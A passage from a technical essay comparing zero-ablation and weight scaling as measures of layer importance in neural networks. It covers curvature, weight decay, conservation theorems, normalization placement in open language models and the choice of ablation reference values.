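Training itself flattens the curve near α = 1. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradient is zero, so the slope θ · ∇L is zero for every layer. What remains is the curvature. To second order,

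I(α) ≈ −(1 − α) θ · ∇L + ½(1 − α)² θ · Hθ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's parameters. With c short for θ · Hθ and the first term gone, the score is 0.005c at α = 0.9, 0.125c at α = 0.5 and 0.5c at α = 0.

If this formula held all the way to zero, the curves would be proportional and the two tests would agree perfectly, so a vanishing slope does not by itself prevent agreement. Disagreement comes from the higher-order terms that the formula leaves out. Abbes and colleagues give the same expansion for zeroing a layer and say that those terms are not negligible, because setting all the weights to zero is a large step.

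In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla tested how well curvature predicts the error caused by removing parameters. They scored each parameter of a digit-recognition network by ½hθ², where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that parameter alone, and deleted parameters starting with the lowest scores. The predicted and actual errors agreed well until they had deleted about 800 of the 2,578 parameters, or 30%. Beyond that, the actual error rose faster than predicted. They attribute this to interactions between deleted parameters, which their score ignores, and to higher-order terms, which matter more for large parameters.

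Zeroing a layer has both difficulties because it deletes every parameter at once, including the largest. Interactions between parameters can make the combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For example, if the loss is ½(w₁ − w₂)² and both weights are 1, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, so the two single scores add up to 1. Deleting both leaves the loss at 0, as does scaling both by any common factor. The curvature c for a whole layer includes these interactions, which a sum of single-parameter scores omits.

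Le Cun and colleagues also used charts of their scores to decide which parts of a larger network to cut, and removed its second-to-last layer. The squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on the test images, but the network misclassified a smaller share of the test digits. The layer's apparent importance therefore depends on which of these three measures is used.

The unequal exponents of attention and feed-forward parts also have a larger effect near a minimum. If the loss rises in proportion to the share of output removed, as assumed earlier, they can make the scores of two equally important parts differ by a factor of at most 1.5. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of that share, so the limit is 1.5², or 2.25. At α = 0.9, with the attention pattern fixed, the factor is (27.1/19)², or about 2.0.

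The average slope can be zero even when individual examples have nonzero slopes, because shrinking a layer may raise the loss on one text and lower it on another. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used this observation to build a pruning score that averages the absolute value of each example's first-order term. If the terms follow a bell curve around zero, the score is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Pruning by absolute changes preserved accuracy better than pruning by signed ones.

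Signed and absolute averages measure different things when comparing layers. A layer with slopes of 0.4 and −0.4 on two texts has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 0.4. An experimenter who uses absolute values for mild scaling and signed values for zeroing may therefore find a disagreement unrelated to the interventions. The signed average vanishes only over the network's training data. On a small test text or a different kind of material, chance or the change of subject can give a layer a clear slope in either direction.

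### Weight decay and the ranking by norm

Most training recipes don't aim at a minimum of the loss alone. They add weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero with a force proportional to its size. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) writes the idealized process, with infinitely small steps, as a change in the parameters proportional to −(∇L + κθ), where κ is the strength of the decay. Training comes to rest when the two terms cancel, so that ∇L = −κθ. Taking the inner product with θ gives the slope of the response curve,

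L′(1) = θ · ∇L = −κ‖θ‖²,

and for a small reduction

I(α) ≈ (1 − α)κ‖θ‖².

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the layer's parameters. Since κ and 1 − α are the same for all layers, mild scaling ranks the layers by squared norm, to first order. With κ = 0.01 and α = 0.9, a layer with a squared norm of 100 scores 0.1, and one with a squared norm of 25 scores 0.025. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and at a stationary point the gradient of the loss exactly balances it. That gradient determines how fast the loss rises when the layer is scaled down.

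Real training usually stops before it reaches rest. The same equation then gives, with time measured so that the learning rate is 1,

−L′(1) = κ‖θ‖² + ½ d‖θ‖²/dt.

Tanaka and colleagues derived the version without weight decay, in which the slope is the negative of the rate at which training is still enlarging the layer's weights. Both terms on the right depend on the size of the weights and how it is changing, and not on the loss the network would have without the layer.

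Weight size can predict that loss poorly. In Mozer and Smolensky's first test, the weight from input B was 39% as large as the weight from A, but B's relevance was 1.3% of A's. When Yvinec and colleagues removed 75% of the parameters by deleting the neurons with the smallest weights, accuracy fell to about 42%, compared with 92% when they chose neurons by weight times gradient. Both results concern single inputs or neurons, and small vision networks are very different from language models, so the results may not apply to whole layers of a language model.

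The norm ranking also requires α to be very close to 1. At α = 0.9, the first-order term is 0.1κ‖θ‖² and the curvature term is 0.005c, so the curvature term is larger when c is more than 20 times κ‖θ‖².

Training details weaken the result further. *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) proves that plain gradient descent with a changing learning rate cannot settle at any fixed point other than zero when the decay does not change along with the rate. The balance between decay and gradient therefore keeps moving, and some layers may keep up with it better than others, which would disturb the ranking. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each gradient entry by a running measure of its size. Once training settles, the slope therefore depends on a weighted norm in which parameters with typically large gradients count for more.

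Layers followed by a normalization that cancels their scale are an exception. Their gradients are perpendicular to their weights, so their slope is zero regardless of their norm. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that weight decay instead drives the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm in these layers towards a steady value of about √(2κ/γ), where κ is the weight decay coefficient and γ is the learning rate.

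*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) sorts existing scores of parameter importance into three families, which correspond to the weight norm, the slope and the curvature. It places GPTQ, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, in the family that uses second-order information. All three quantities describe the response curve near α = 1.

### Factors above 1

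The curve continues past α = 1, where the layer is scaled above its trained strength. Le Cun and colleagues point out that no small change can lower the error at a minimum, so a layer's score should be nearly the same at 1.1 as at 0.9. Weight decay makes the curve asymmetric around α = 1. It keeps the layer smaller than it would be if training minimized the loss alone, so a slight increase in α lowers the training loss.

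Testing on both sides of α = 1 separates slope from curvature. Suppose a layer scores 0.03 at α = 0.9 and −0.01 at α = 1.1. Half the difference is 0.02, which over a step of 0.1 gives a slope of −0.2. Half the sum is 0.01, which equals 0.005c and gives c = 2. The second-order formula then predicts a zero-ablation score of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. If the measured score is 6, the curve steepens somewhere below 0.9, and the mild test missed most of the layer's importance. The reading at 0.9 alone could not give this prediction, since a slope of −0.3 with no curvature would also produce 0.03.

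Factors above 1 are harder to interpret, partly because they have no natural end point like zero. Doubling the parameters of a transformer layer multiplies the output of a gated feed-forward part by about 8 and the attention scores by 4, which sharpens the attention pattern. The layer's output can then outweigh everything else on the residual path, so a ranking at α = 2 would mainly show which layers do the most harm when they are too strong. Even near α = 1, equal steps up and down change the output by slightly different amounts, since a gated part loses 27% at α = 0.9 and gains 33% at α = 1.1. Varying the output factor s directly avoids this asymmetry.

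### Scores averaged along a path

Instead of taking the slope at a single point, some importance scores average it along a path. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced, uses a path through the network's input. The input moves in a straight line from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the real example. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the definition reduces to

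conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dt) dt,

where y is the unit's activation, F is the network's output and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example. Each small change in the activation counts according to the slope of the output at that moment.

Dhamdhere and colleagues motivate this with saturation. In their smallest example, a unit computes y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1). (The paper prints max, but only min saturates.) At x = 1 the activation is 2 and the output is 1, and small changes to the activation have no effect. If a gate scales this unit's activation, the response curve stays flat as the gate goes from 1 to 0.5, then falls to zero as the gate goes to 0. Scaling by 0.9 therefore shows no importance, although removing the unit reduces the output from 1 to 0. The conductance is 1, the same as the effect of removal.

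A threshold produces the opposite error. Let the output be max(y − 1, 0) and the activation 1.1, so the output is 0.1. The slope is 1, and multiplying it by the activation gives a predicted drop of 1.1 on removal, eleven times the true figure. Scaling the unit by 0.9 reduces the output to zero, so the mild test and removal produce the same score. In a network with both units, the mild test ranks the threshold unit above the saturated one, and zeroing reverses the order.

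Conductance differs from the average slope of a response curve, however, because it involves moving the input, which changes every layer at once, while a response curve changes one layer and keeps the input fixed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that an activation may rise and fall as the input changes. In a response curve, opening the gate from 0 to 1 can only raise the unit's share of its normal output.

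Conductance also cannot rank the layers of a plain chain. The conductances of all units in a hidden layer add up to the difference between the output for the example and the output for the baseline, and this total is the same for every layer. Conductance can therefore only compare units within a layer. In a residual network, the total is split between the vector x that a block receives and the contribution f(x) that it adds, so f(x)'s share can differ from block to block.

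Averaging along the path doesn't always predict the effect of removal better than the slope at the end. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters, groups of units that detect the same pattern, from an image-recognition network and measured the change in the score of the predicted label. Over 100 images, the effect of removal had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, which averages along the path, and 0.92 with the product of slope and activation. In a network that judges the sentiment of reviews, the figures were 0.88 and 0.99. They think this advantage is partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is close to taking a slope. One filter among 5,484 is a small component, so its response curve can't bend much. The filters in the image test also differed between the methods, because each method was tested on its own top ten per image.

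Shrikumar and colleagues removed larger groups of units from a network that reads handwritten digits. They chose the 10% of units in a layer whose activations had moved furthest from baseline and reset those units to their baseline activations, which need not be zero. The path-averaged score had practically the same average error as the single slope, 457.9 against 457.3 in the first layer and 255.5 against 255.3 in the second, but took about 40 times as long to compute. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the actual change in output only when all the units are removed at once, and these experiments removed a subset.

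For a whole layer, the exact path average along the layer's own scaling equals I(0), the zero-ablation score. Running the network twice, once with the layer intact and once with its parameters set to zero, gives this score without gradients. Integrating along the path is worth the extra computation only for dividing the total among the layer's parameters or units, or for finding the part of the curve where the damage occurs.

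## Networks in which scaling cannot tell layers apart

In a plain chain of ReLU layers without biases, all layers have the same response curve, whatever their weights, so neither zero-ablation nor uniform scaling can rank them. If normalization directly follows a layer's weights, the layer's curve is flat for every positive scaling factor and changes only at zero. Mild scaling then gives all such layers a score of zero, while zero-ablation can still rank them.

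### A plain chain without biases

Take a network that classifies its input by applying n matrices in turn, with ReLU between them:

y = Wₙ · ReLU(Wₙ₋₁ ··· ReLU(W₁x))

The entries of y are the final scores, one per class, and softmax turns them into probabilities. ReLU and the other matrices pass a positive factor on, so multiplying any one matrix by α turns the final scores into αy. With three classes, final scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class correct, the loss changes as follows:

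| Factor on any one layer | Final scores | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 3.6, 1.8, 0 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The last loss is ln 3, the loss for a uniform guess among three classes. Zeroing any layer gives this loss, because every later layer then receives zeros and has no bias to add. Accuracy doesn't change until α reaches zero, since multiplying all the scores by a positive factor doesn't change which is highest.

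On an example the network gets wrong, scaling a layer down lowers the loss. If the second class were correct, the loss would fall from 2.14 to 1.41 at α = 0.5 and to 1.10 at zero. Scaling any layer by α is equivalent to dividing the final scores by a temperature of 1/α, so the response curve, which all layers share, shows how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy and contains no information about individual layers. The two tests agree here only because each gives every layer the same score.

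### The conservation theorem

Tanaka and colleagues proved a more general result about the slope at α = 1, the sum of each parameter times its gradient. Their theorem covers feedforward networks whose activation functions satisfy φ(z) = z·φ′(z), as ReLU does. It concerns any set of parameters that exactly separates the input from the output, which means that every path from input to output passes through the set and that the set contains no parameter it could do without. For every such set, the sum is the same:

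Σ θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ = Σ yₖ · ∂L/∂yₖ

The proof starts with a single hidden unit, which receives the sum z and outputs h = φ(z). The sum of weight times gradient is z · ∂L/∂z over the unit's incoming weights and h · ∂L/∂h over its outgoing weights. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂z = φ′(z) · ∂L/∂h, so the incoming sum is z·φ′(z) · ∂L/∂h. The condition on φ makes this equal to the outgoing sum. Since this holds for every unit, adjacent layers have the same total. Repeating the step layer by layer leads to the final scores.

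In the three-class example, the loss has slopes of −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02 with respect to the three scores. Multiplying these by 4, 2 and 0 and adding the results gives −0.30, the slope for every layer. From this slope, the predicted rise in loss at α = 0.9 is 0.030, and the actual rise is 0.033. The theorem holds at any parameter values, including those of a network in which one layer is already scaled down, so the whole curves coincide and not just their slopes at α = 1.

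Scaling can distinguish layers again when the network has biases. Each bias adds its own signal, so a separating set has to include the layer's weights and biases and the biases of all later layers. The layer's own slope is then the common total minus the terms for those later biases. Suppose the last layer's bias supplies 1 of the 4 points in the first score. Halving an earlier layer then halves only the other 3 points, which gives scores of 2.5, 1 and 0 and a loss of 0.27. Halving the last layer together with its bias gives a loss of 0.41, as before. Zeroing the earlier layer gives a loss of 0.55, and zeroing the last layer with its bias gives 1.10. Both tests now rank the last layer higher, but only because there is no later bias to add to the scores when that layer is scaled down or removed.

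Dividing each slope by the layer's number of parameters ranks the layers only by size. If one layer has a thousand parameters and another a million, the small layer's average per parameter is a thousand times as large. Tanaka and colleagues use this to explain why pruning methods based on weight times gradient can delete an entire layer while other layers still have parameters that could be removed. The largest layer has the lowest average, so these methods remove its parameters first. In an untrained 19-layer VGG-type network, the same inverse relationship between layer size and average score held for two popular pruning scores that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

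The theorem also rules out ranking layers by norm. Tanaka and colleagues point out that under idealized training without weight decay, the squared norms of all layers in a chain change at the same rate, so the differences between them keep their initial values. With weight decay of strength κ, the balance derived earlier for real and idealized training implies that the difference between two layers' squared norms shrinks in proportion to e^(−2κt), where t is training time. When training comes to rest, all layers have the same norm, so ranking by norm also gives a tie. When Tanaka and colleagues trained the VGG network on CIFAR-10, the average squared weight in each layer became closer to inversely proportional to layer size, so the layers' squared norms became more nearly equal.

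### Why a residual branch escapes

Some paths from input to output bypass a residual block's parameters, because x also travels along the shortcut. Conservation still holds at every unit, but the block's parameters receive only part of the total, and the shortcut carries the rest. The parameters' share can differ from block to block.

For example, let block A add a full copy of its input to the residual path and let block B, which follows it, add half a copy of what it receives. Together they triple the vector that enters A. If the final scores are again 4, 2 and 0, the results are:

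| | Scores that remain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Halving A | 75% | 0.24 |
| Halving B | 83% | 0.20 |
| Zeroing A | 50% | 0.41 |
| Zeroing B | 67% | 0.29 |

Block A's parameters account for half of the total slope and block B's for a third, so both tests rank A higher. Neither block has a bias and each uses a single matrix, so the shortcut alone makes the layers distinguishable.

Transformers also depart from the theorem's conditions because softmax and SiLU do not satisfy φ(z) = z·φ′(z), and normalization breaks the argument at every layer. The theorem therefore does not force the layers of SmolLM2 to tie.

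### Weights directly followed by normalization

Normalization removes a vector's size, so halving the weights directly before it leaves the result unchanged. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced a version that also subtracts the mean, lists this invariance for any scaling of the entire weight matrix. At α = 0, however, the weights output only zeros, which have no direction for normalization to preserve. The importance score is therefore zero for every positive α and equals the full effect of removal at α = 0.

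Scale invariance holds only for positive factors, but some definitions allow others. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) allows the factor α to be any real number, and Tanaka and colleagues allow any number except zero. A negative factor reverses the sign of the normalized vector, and a factor of zero is zero-ablation, which can give a different result from scaling by a positive factor.

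In a network made up of such layers, the tests disagree completely because of the architecture alone. An experimenter may not notice, because the measured scaling scores will rarely be exactly zero. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 introduces rounding errors, and the resulting tiny differences in loss still produce a ranking. A factor of 0.5 shows the tie more clearly, because halving is exact in binary arithmetic except for extremely small numbers.

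The jump is actually a very steep slope, because most implementations add a small constant, ε, to the mean square before taking the root, to prevent division by zero. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) therefore limits the invariance to cases where ε is small enough to ignore. *ArchSpace* (2026) gives ε = 10⁻⁶ for its versions of Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3. With that value, an output whose root mean square is 1 keeps 99.5% of its normalized size at α = 0.01, 71% at 0.001 and 10% at 0.0001. An output whose root mean square is 0.01 is already down to about 71% at α = 0.1.

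Scaling a layer can still change the output of a network that normalizes each layer's input instead of its output. *Layer Normalization* notes that a model is not invariant to scaling its weights if the normalization comes only before them, as it does in SmolLM2. The next layer normalizes x + αf(x), but only f(x) has been scaled, so the sum points in a different direction. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes exact invariance for transformers of this kind, but calls the assumption a "strong idealisation" that residual connections, among other things, break. The assumption is too strong for measuring layer importance, because under exact invariance Wietrzykowski's mild scaling of nine SmolLM2 layers could not have raised the perplexity.

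### Which open models normalize after each part

Llama normalizes the input of each attention and feed-forward part, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) credits its design with a strong influence on Qwen and Mistral. Several recent model families also normalize each part's output. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula x + Norm(f(Norm(x))), and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes normalization on both sides. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* reports the same "sandwich" for Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, released in October 2026. Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, follows Gemma in this respect, according to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. *Olmo 3* (2025) largely keeps the design of OLMo 2, which *LayerRoPE* writes as x + Norm(f(x)).

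| Position of the normalization | Output | Examples | Effect of scaling a part's last matrix by a positive α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the part | x + f(Norm(x)) | SmolLM2, Llama 3 | Contribution shrinks to α |
| After the part | x + Norm(f(x)) | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | None |
| Before and after the part | x + Norm(f(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 4, Trinity Large, Muse Glimmer, Kolibri-1 | None |
| After the addition | Norm(x + f(x)) | The original transformer | The mixture of x and f(x) changes |

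Uniform scaling changes more than a layer's last matrix, but in Olmo 3 normalization cancels most of the effect. Scaling all four attention matrices by 0.9 does practically nothing, because the normalization of queries and keys cancels the factor on the attention scores and the output normalization cancels the factors from the value and output matrices. In the feed-forward part, the SiLU gate makes hidden units shrink by slightly different amounts. Normalization removes the shrinkage they have in common and leaves only the change in direction. Mild scaling of an Olmo 3 layer therefore measures little more than how far SiLU departs from proportionality at that layer's usual gate inputs, whereas zeroing the same matrices removes the layer's entire contribution.

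In some models, scaling still has an effect in attention too. Trinity Large and Muse Glimmer multiply the attention output by gates between 0 and 1. Shrinking the weights that control these gates moves every gate towards one half, which changes the output's direction as well as its size. Meta's Muse Spark Open contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and selects a few for each token. It normalizes each expert's output before combining the outputs, so scaling an expert's last matrix has no effect.

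Scaling the gains of the output normalization has a different effect from scaling the matrices before it. In Trinity Large, the gains determine how much each part adds to the residual path. They start training at 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, which is about 0.13 for the model's 60 layers. If an experimenter scales the gains together with the matrices, the size of the contribution is multiplied by exactly α, though its direction may also change. At α = 0.9, a feed-forward part in Olmo 3 then loses about 10% of its output, compared with 27% in SmolLM2 when only the matrices shrink.

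### Batch normalization and its stored statistics

Image networks often use batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's values across a batch of examples. During training, it replaces a unit's value z with (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the current batch, and then applies a learned gain and shift. Scaling the unit's incoming weights by α multiplies z, μ and σ by α, so α cancels, as it does in layer normalization.

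At test time, the network uses averages of μ and σ that it stored during training. These stay fixed when the experimenter scales the weights, so the normalized value becomes (αz − μ)/σ. Suppose a unit has μ = 2, σ = 1 and values mostly between 1 and 3. Its normalized values then mostly run from −1 to 1 without scaling, from −1.1 to 0.7 at α = 0.9, and from −1.5 to −0.5 at α = 0.5. If a ReLU follows directly, the unit outputs zero for all these inputs at α = 0.5, while a unit with μ = 0 would still output half its original value. Much of the measured importance therefore depends on how large the stored means are compared with the standard deviations.

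Recomputing the statistics after the scaling would restore the original output exactly. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) shows how much damage stale statistics can cause in a related setting. The experiment pruned 80% of the weights in every layer of a small network that recognizes 34 kinds of internet traffic, then fine-tuned the rest. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, fell by 0.271, from 0.542 to 0.271. Recomputing the normalization statistics on unlabelled training data, without changing any weights, reduced that loss to 0.039. Pruning distorts a layer in more ways than uniform scaling does, but recomputing the statistics still repaired most of the damage.

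The batch normalization mode also affects zero-ablation. When the weights are zero, the unit outputs its shift in training mode, which uses statistics from the current batch. With stored statistics, it outputs the shift minus the gain times μ/σ. These constants can differ greatly. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that gains and shifts are not scale-invariant in general. Zeroing them along with the weights makes the output zero in either mode. Tanaka and colleagues found that the mode also matters for pruning scores. In training mode, their conservation theorem is replaced by the rule that weight times gradient sums to zero over each unit's incoming weights.

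### Scaling two layers in opposite directions

Different weights can produce the same network function. In a ReLU chain, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by a positive c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves every output unchanged. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes this rescaling symmetry for two adjacent layers. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines it for single units, each with its own factor. A sound measure of layer importance should give the same result for all these versions of a network.

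Zero-ablation and uniform scaling both give the same results when a network's layers are rescaled without changing its function. The order in which a layer is multiplied by α and c doesn't matter, so scaling the layer by α has the same effect in the rescaled network as in the original. The whole response curve is therefore unchanged, including its end at zero, and so are its slope θ · ∇L and curvature θ · Hθ. In the slope, for example, the weights grow by c and the gradients shrink by c.

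Adding noise of a fixed size is a different matter. Take a single ReLU unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, and an input of 1:

| Change | Output with u = 1, v = 4 | Output with u = 10, v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Either weight multiplied by 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Either weight set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 added to u | 4.4 | 4.04 |
| 0.1 added to v | 4.1 | 5 |

In the first version, the incoming weight looks four times as important as the outgoing one. In the second, the outgoing weight looks 25 times as important, although both networks compute the same function. Noise proportional to each weight avoids this problem. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) argues similarly that distances between networks should ideally not depend on the choice of c.

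Weight norms and gradient lengths fail in the same way, because rescaling changes both. *The Local Learning Coefficient* notes that this weakness has undermined measures of the loss's flatness around a trained network that rely on the Hessian alone. The choice of c also matters when the network is retrained. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a unit changes the relative learning speeds of its incoming and outgoing weight directions. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore recover differently after an experimenter deletes a layer and trains the rest.

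The symmetry extends to networks with shortcuts, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes, but there it applies to the hidden units inside a branch. Multiplying a residual block's output by c and dividing the next block's weights by c changes the function, because the shortcut carries the block's input x to the next block without the factor c. In SmolLM2, the rescalings that preserve the function exactly are within a layer. The value matrix can be multiplied by c if the output matrix is divided by c, and the same is true of the query and key matrices. Uniform scaling multiplies both matrices in each pair by the same α, so the layer's score does not depend on how training divided the size between them.

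## Zero as a reference value, and compensation by later components

A zeroing score can be too high or too low as a measure of a layer's importance. The layer may never have output zero in training, so zeroing it gives later layers input unlike anything they were trained on, which raises the score. Later components may also change their outputs in ways that compensate for the missing output, which lowers the score. Uniform scaling moves the output towards zero, so it can have both effects too.

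### What takes the place of the output

Every ablation puts something where the layer's output was. With r for this reference value and s for the output factor, a partial or complete replacement turns f(x) into

s·f(x) + (1 − s)·r.

With r = 0, this mixture is ordinary scaling of the output, and s = 0 gives zero-ablation. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use the same mixture but take r from a paired input that calls for a different answer. They learn an ordering of a model's components from mixtures of many strengths, then test it with complete replacement. On a public benchmark, the ordering scored 5.6 on average, against 1.95 for the next-best method. An ordering learned from partial replacement can therefore work under complete replacement, at least when training aims for that.

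Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the usual choices of r:

| Ablation | Reference value r | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing in the output |
| Mean | The average output over a set of inputs | The part of the output common to all inputs |
| Resample | The output for another input, drawn at random | The usual size and spread of outputs |
| Counterfactual | The output for a paired input with the relevant detail changed | Whatever the two inputs share |
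| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | The most useful output that ignores the input |

An invented example shows how much the choice of reference value can matter. Suppose three layers each output a single number that takes one of three equally common values, and the loss is the squared distance between the original output and its replacement.

| Intervention | Layer A: 9, 10, 11 | Layer B: −1, 0, 1 | Layer C: −5, 0, 5 |
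|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100.7 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Halving the output | 25.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Resample | 1.3 | 1.3 | 33.3 |

Zeroing ranks A far above C, while mean ablation ranks C first and gives A and B the same score. The optimal constant here is the mean, because the loss is a squared distance. Layer A outputs roughly 10 whatever the input, so a stored constant could replace most of what it does. Whether A is important depends on whether that constant counts as part of the layer's work. Halving gives the same order as zeroing because both move the output towards zero. Two tests can therefore produce the same ranking and still disagree with a third that uses a different reference value.

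### Missing information and false information

Replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the output carried about the input, and only this loss measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The replacement may make the rest of the network treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the information from other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training. The off-distribution objection to zero-ablation is about such combinations.

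Li and Janson keep spoofing small with optimal ablation, which replaces the output with whichever constant keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the intact model's. No other ablation that ignores the input can give a lower score. Drawing the replacement at random, for example, gives the average loss over the possible constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. If another such ablation scores higher than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing, because both withhold all information about the input. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For a layer of SmolLM2, it would be a vector of 576 numbers if every token position got the same one.

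They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". For each attention head and feed-forward part, they computed the score under every method:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
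| Optimal score as a share of this score, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

By this estimate, spoofing accounts for about nine tenths of the median zeroing score. The second row matters more for a ranking. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the older measures of deletion when a suitable paired input exists, and zeroing agrees with it less than the other methods do.

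The 11.1% may depend on the task, however, because the optimal constant is fitted to it. Every sentence in this task ends with a name. A component that makes names in general more likely is useful here, but a constant can do the same, so the component gets a low score, whereas zeroing counts its contribution. On varied text the constant would have to suit many kinds of sentence, and the gap between the methods could be quite different.

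### Where the choice changes the result

In pruning, the choice of reference value can determine how much of a model can be removed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) pruned GPT-2 small for the task of completing three-letter acronyms. The method went from the last layer to the first, ablating one component at a time and permanently removing it if the model's predictions changed by less than a set threshold. With zero-ablation, it could remove up to about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, a model 33% smaller, with just two of its 144 attention heads and all its feed-forward parts, still answered every test item correctly. A model 66% smaller, with three heads and six feed-forward parts, scored 83.6%. These size reductions exclude the tables that convert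 between tokens and vectors.

García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to later components, which are more likely to receive unusual inputs after zeroing. Pruning by zero-ablation deletes the component, while pruning by mean ablation replaces it with a stored constant, and some of mean ablation's advantage may come from those constants. For someone who intends to delete a whole layer without replacing it, the zeroing score still measures exactly how much the deletion will affect performance.

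Other findings barely depend on the reference value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and feed-forward parts that mattered most to each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, then zeroed them. Zeroing the components chosen for a different task did almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. With one of their two selection methods, the difference in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points. Because they consider zero arbitrary, they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. The drops in accuracy were highly correlated with those from zeroing and supported the same conclusion.

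Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to one task with values from an altered input. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, such as two forms of arithmetic, and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. Mean ablation and zeroing gave similar results.

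These two studies compare how much ablating sets of components damages different tasks, so any distortion from the reference value affects both sides of the comparison. But when a ranking includes one component with a large constant output and another without, zeroing distorts only the first one's score, as with layers A and C above. A ranking of layers therefore depends more on the choice of reference value than these results suggest.

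### Initial weights instead of zero

The reference value can also be a set of weights. Re-initialization resets one layer's parameters to the values they had before training and leaves the other layers trained. Zhang, Bengio and Singer tried this in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). Resetting some layers caused little loss of performance, while resetting others, which they called critical, ruined it.

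Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) turned this all-or-nothing test into a graded one in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*. With θ for a layer's trained weights and θ₀ for its initial ones, they move the layer along the straight line

αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.

Uniform scaling follows the same formula with θ₀ = 0. At each point on the line they also add random noise with standard deviation σ and check whether the training error stays below a chosen limit. The layer's criticality is the smallest value of

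α²‖θ − θ₀‖² / σ²

that passes this check. The score is low if the layer can return most of the way to its initial weights and tolerate a lot of noise there. For example, suppose that the squared distance between θ and θ₀ is 100. A layer that works after a complete reset has a criticality of 0. One that has to stay at α = 0.5, and tolerates noise of 0.1 there, has a criticality of 0.25 × 100 / 0.01 = 2,500. If it had to stay at α = 1 with the same noise, the figure would be 10,000.

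Moving a layer's weights towards random weights θ₀ instead of towards zero avoids two difficulties. In a plain chain of layers, a zeroed layer blocks the signal, while a layer with random weights still passes much of it on in scrambled form. Layers directly followed by normalization tie at every α above zero when their weights are scaled towards zero, but not when the weights move towards θ₀, because this changes the direction of the weights as well as their size.

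Criticality measures how much the network depends on what a layer learned, while zero-ablation measures how much it depends on having the layer at all. A layer whose weights hardly changed in training therefore gets a criticality close to zero, even if the network would fail without it. Measuring criticality also requires the initial weights, which the makers of many open models don't release. Fresh random weights from the same distribution are a poor substitute, because they generally did more damage than the original initial weights in Zhang, Bengio and Singer's experiments.

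### The Hydra effect

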